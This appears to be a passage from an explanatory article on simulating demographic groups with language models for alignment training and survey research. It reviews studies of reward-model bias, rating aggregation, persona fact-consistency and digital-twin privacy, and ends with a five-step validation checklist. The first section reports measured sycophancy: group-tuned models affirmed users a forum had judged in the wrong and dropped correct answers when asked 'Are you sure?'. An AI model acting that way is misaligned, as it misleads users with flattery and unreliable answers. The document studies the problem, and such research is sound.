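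Versions for Democrats and Republicans behaved differently on the sycophancy tests, even though the tests never named a group. In one test, the models replied to posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly. The forum had judged these people to be in the wrong. Versions for Democrats affirmed them more strongly, scoring 0.26 to 0.34 points higher than versions for Republicans on a five-point scale. In another test, the researchers challenged the models' factual answers by asking, "Are you sure?" Versions for Democrats abandoned a correct answer on 6.4 to 18.5 percent of questions, depending on the base model, and versions for Republicans on 7.5 to 25.3 percent.

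Some of these changes may come from the opinions in the training data and have little to do with flattery. One Reddit author had left work for five hours when his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic version took his side, while the Republican version stressed workplace policy. The most similar training question was whether people had reduced their work hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans.

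This similarity exposes a weakness of the method, although the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the question caused the replies. The survey questions were about what people had done, but the conversion turned their circumstances into positions for an assistant to defend. For example, a worker who couldn't afford shorter hours answered "no", and the model was trained on that answer as an argument.

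The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on chosen replies alone made the models blunter for every group, probably because the replies in the training data never hedged. When users suggested wrong answers, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy fell by 11.9 points after this kind of training, compared with 4.2 after DPO. The researchers trained each version only once. As a further control, they suggest training models on randomly formed groups to show how much of the change comes from the group's identity and how much from training on any set of firm opinions.

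### Judges with opinions of their own

Developers can also let an existing reward model choose between replies, but these models favour some groups' opinions too. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer to 493 OpinionQA questions and converted the scores into answer distributions. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched Americans from the South and people with less formal education, and were less close to some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Yang found no evidence that prompting could steer the models away from their biases.

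The reward models may rank the groups similarly partly because their scores barely distinguish between answers. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces an almost even distribution, which will be closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Several such models would rank the groups alike without favouring anyone's views. Comparing each group's answers with a perfectly even distribution would show how much of the ranking this explains.

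Human raters also disagree with each other, and how developers handle the disagreement can matter more than whom they ask. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85 percent of the time. The researchers trained seven models on ratings from different groups, then had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.

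The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each reply, 0.158 when they used the majority's rating, and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. The amount of data could explain part of this, since keeping every rating gives about three examples per reply, and requiring unanimity discards most replies. But averaging and majority voting start from the same replies, and averaging did much better. The minority's ratings therefore seem to contain useful information, which simulated raters would not provide if they nearly all agreed.

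GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its scores can't show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have to ask women to rate that model's replies.

### Facts that should not depend on the group

A carer who asks how much of a medicine is safe for an 80-year-old should get the same answer whatever the prompt says about the carer's politics. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that one model answered 62 percent of objective questions correctly with an Obama supporter's persona and 54 percent with a Trump supporter's. The paper's method trains a model to vary its style with the group while keeping the facts constant.

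Eight copies of the model, each with a persona from a different group, answer the same question over up to four rounds. Between rounds, another model compares the answers and gives feedback. Each copy's reward is

truth + λ₁ × style − λ₂ × |truth − average truth of all eight|

where the λs set how much each part counts. Suppose truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, λ₂ is 1, and we ignore style. If six copies are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.75, so the right copies get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.75. If all eight are right, each gets 1. The training also gives extra weight to groups with low rewards, so that the model can't succeed by serving most groups well and neglecting one.

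With Qwen3-4B on the MMLU-Pro test, training raised average accuracy from 76.7 to 80.5 percent and accuracy for the worst-served group from 71.4 to 80.0 percent. When the prompt also specified a style, average accuracy rose from 75.2 to 83.1 percent, but the gap between the average and the worst-served group only narrowed from 8.1 to 7.4 points.

The evidence on style is weaker because language models generated the personas, and GPT-4o both assigned each persona a preferred style and judged whether the replies matched it. A model could do well by learning GPT-4o's stereotypes about older people or the less educated. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that generated personas can contain such biases. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it can't be used for questions such as what carers should request from their manager.

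### Where a synthetic panel can help

Synthetic perspectives are most useful when someone can check each one before acting on it. A researcher who pilots a questionnaire on simulated carers might notice that "your usual working hours" makes no sense for people on rotating shifts. That problem is real whether or not the simulated carers are typical. Simulated workers might also raise an objection that a company planning fixed schedules has overlooked, for example that workers could no longer swap shifts at the last minute, and the company can then ask real workers about it. The objection can be worth checking even if only one simulated worker raises it, because the number who do doesn't show how many real workers share it.

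Another argument for simulation is that it costs less than surveys. A program can look for objections from hundreds of groups that nobody would pay to survey, and a rough attempt may be better than considering only the largest groups. This argument is weaker for training data. Nobody will read 317,200 comparisons, and errors from the same model tend to be biased in the same direction, so collecting more comparisons doesn't cancel the errors out.

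The people described have not agreed to any of this, and they usually have no chance to correct it. Training is harder to excuse, because opinions they may not hold then shape how a product behaves. Synthetic feedback can also be mistaken for consultation. If a company said that its assistant reflects "feedback from 1,586 users", most readers would assume that the users were people. A manager could cite a simulated vote between two rotas as a reason not to hold a real one. In a real consultation, workers can reject both rotas, propose a third, and complain later if the manager ignores them. Anyone who publishes synthetic results should therefore say prominently that no members of the group took part.

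### Which personal details does the model need?

Consent is also a problem when organisations simulate particular people. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of its panel members by giving a language model each person's demographics and earlier answers. This information can identify people even without their names. In the Pew data used in the paper, four demographic details singled out 0.1 percent of respondents, eight earlier answers singled out 18 percent, and all twelve together singled out 90 percent.

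To test when respondents' demographics are worth disclosing, the researchers gave eleven open models eight of each respondent's answers and asked them to predict others. They then added the respondent's own 15-item profile, another respondent's profile, a census record or a synthetic persona. The respondent's own profile reduced the typical model's error in whole-population estimates by less than one percentage point, and another person's profile worked about as well. A survey organisation therefore has little reason to disclose real profiles for such estimates.

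Comparisons between groups did depend on the respondent's own profile. In the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 41.8 percent of the real differences between groups with that profile, 22.6 percent with no profile, and 11.6 percent with someone else's.

Most of that improvement came from the label. Respondents earning $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the researchers shuffled the profiles among respondents, the gap between simulated respondents with those two income labels was 51 points. When they grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes, the gap was only 2 points. The models relied on the income in the prompt and made little use of the person's earlier answers.

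For a new group, a model has only a label to work from, so it matters which differences between groups a label can predict. The typical model reproduced 76 percent of differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of differences in attitudes. A regression fitted to real answers reproduced 92 and 77 percent, respectively. Religious differences in attitudes almost completely disappeared in the models' answers, and seven of the eleven models reversed the difference between atheists and Catholics on whether the government is responsible for retirement income. Correctly predicting who owns shares therefore doesn't show that a model can predict what those people think about inequality.

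Wang and colleagues recommend testing how much personal information to disclose on questions that people have already answered, then using the least revealing profile that is accurate enough. Researchers comparing age groups, for example, have no reason to give the model anyone's religion.

### Five checks for a new group

The company with the rota question has no survey of shift workers who care for a parent, but it can still check a simulation in five steps, starting with those that need no new respondents. If it changes the model, it has to repeat the steps from the beginning.

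1. *Compare the description with two simpler predictions.* Surveys do record shift workers and carers separately, so the first test uses questions with published answers from those two groups. The company runs the model with and without each description. It also uses the national answer shares as a group-blind baseline. It should stop if the description doesn't beat both, unless it needs only the differences between groups.

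2. *Swap the group.* The company replaces "shift workers" with "people who work office hours" and compares the change in the model's answers with the real difference. It should test attitudes separately from circumstances. It should stop if the answers hardly change, or if they move in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one. If the direction is right but the model greatly exaggerates the differences, its percentages are unusable.

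3. *Ask a small sample of members.* With 100 members, two random halves would differ by about 8 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, which gives the noise floor. Suppose the model predicts 74 percent support for early schedules and the national figure is 60. If 55 of the 100 agree, the model is off by 19 points and the national figure by 5, so the company should stop. If 71 agree, the model is off by 3 and the national figure by 11, which is encouraging. One question could be luck, so the decision should rest on the average over several. If both errors are below the floor, the sample can't justify using the model. For training data, members should compare the same pairs of replies as the simulated carers did, and the company should keep the split in their choices. After training, it should also test the assistant for changes in sycophancy and factual accuracy.

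4. *Reword the description.* Someone should write at least five versions before seeing the sample's answers, so that nobody can pick the wording that happens to fit. The company should stop if rewording moves the answer by as much as the group differs from the public. If one version gives 74 percent and another 62, the difference of 12 points is larger than the 11 points between the members' 71 percent and the national 60.

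5. *Ask other members to review the perspectives.* If one member in ten holds a view that the perspectives omit, a random panel of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including someone who holds it. Reviewers should say what is missing and what no one in their position would say, because almost any fluent text will seem plausible. If they find a serious omission, the company should stop until it has corrected the perspectives and repeated the checks. It should also ask whether they accept this use of a simulation in their name, and stop if they don't, however accurate the model has proved.
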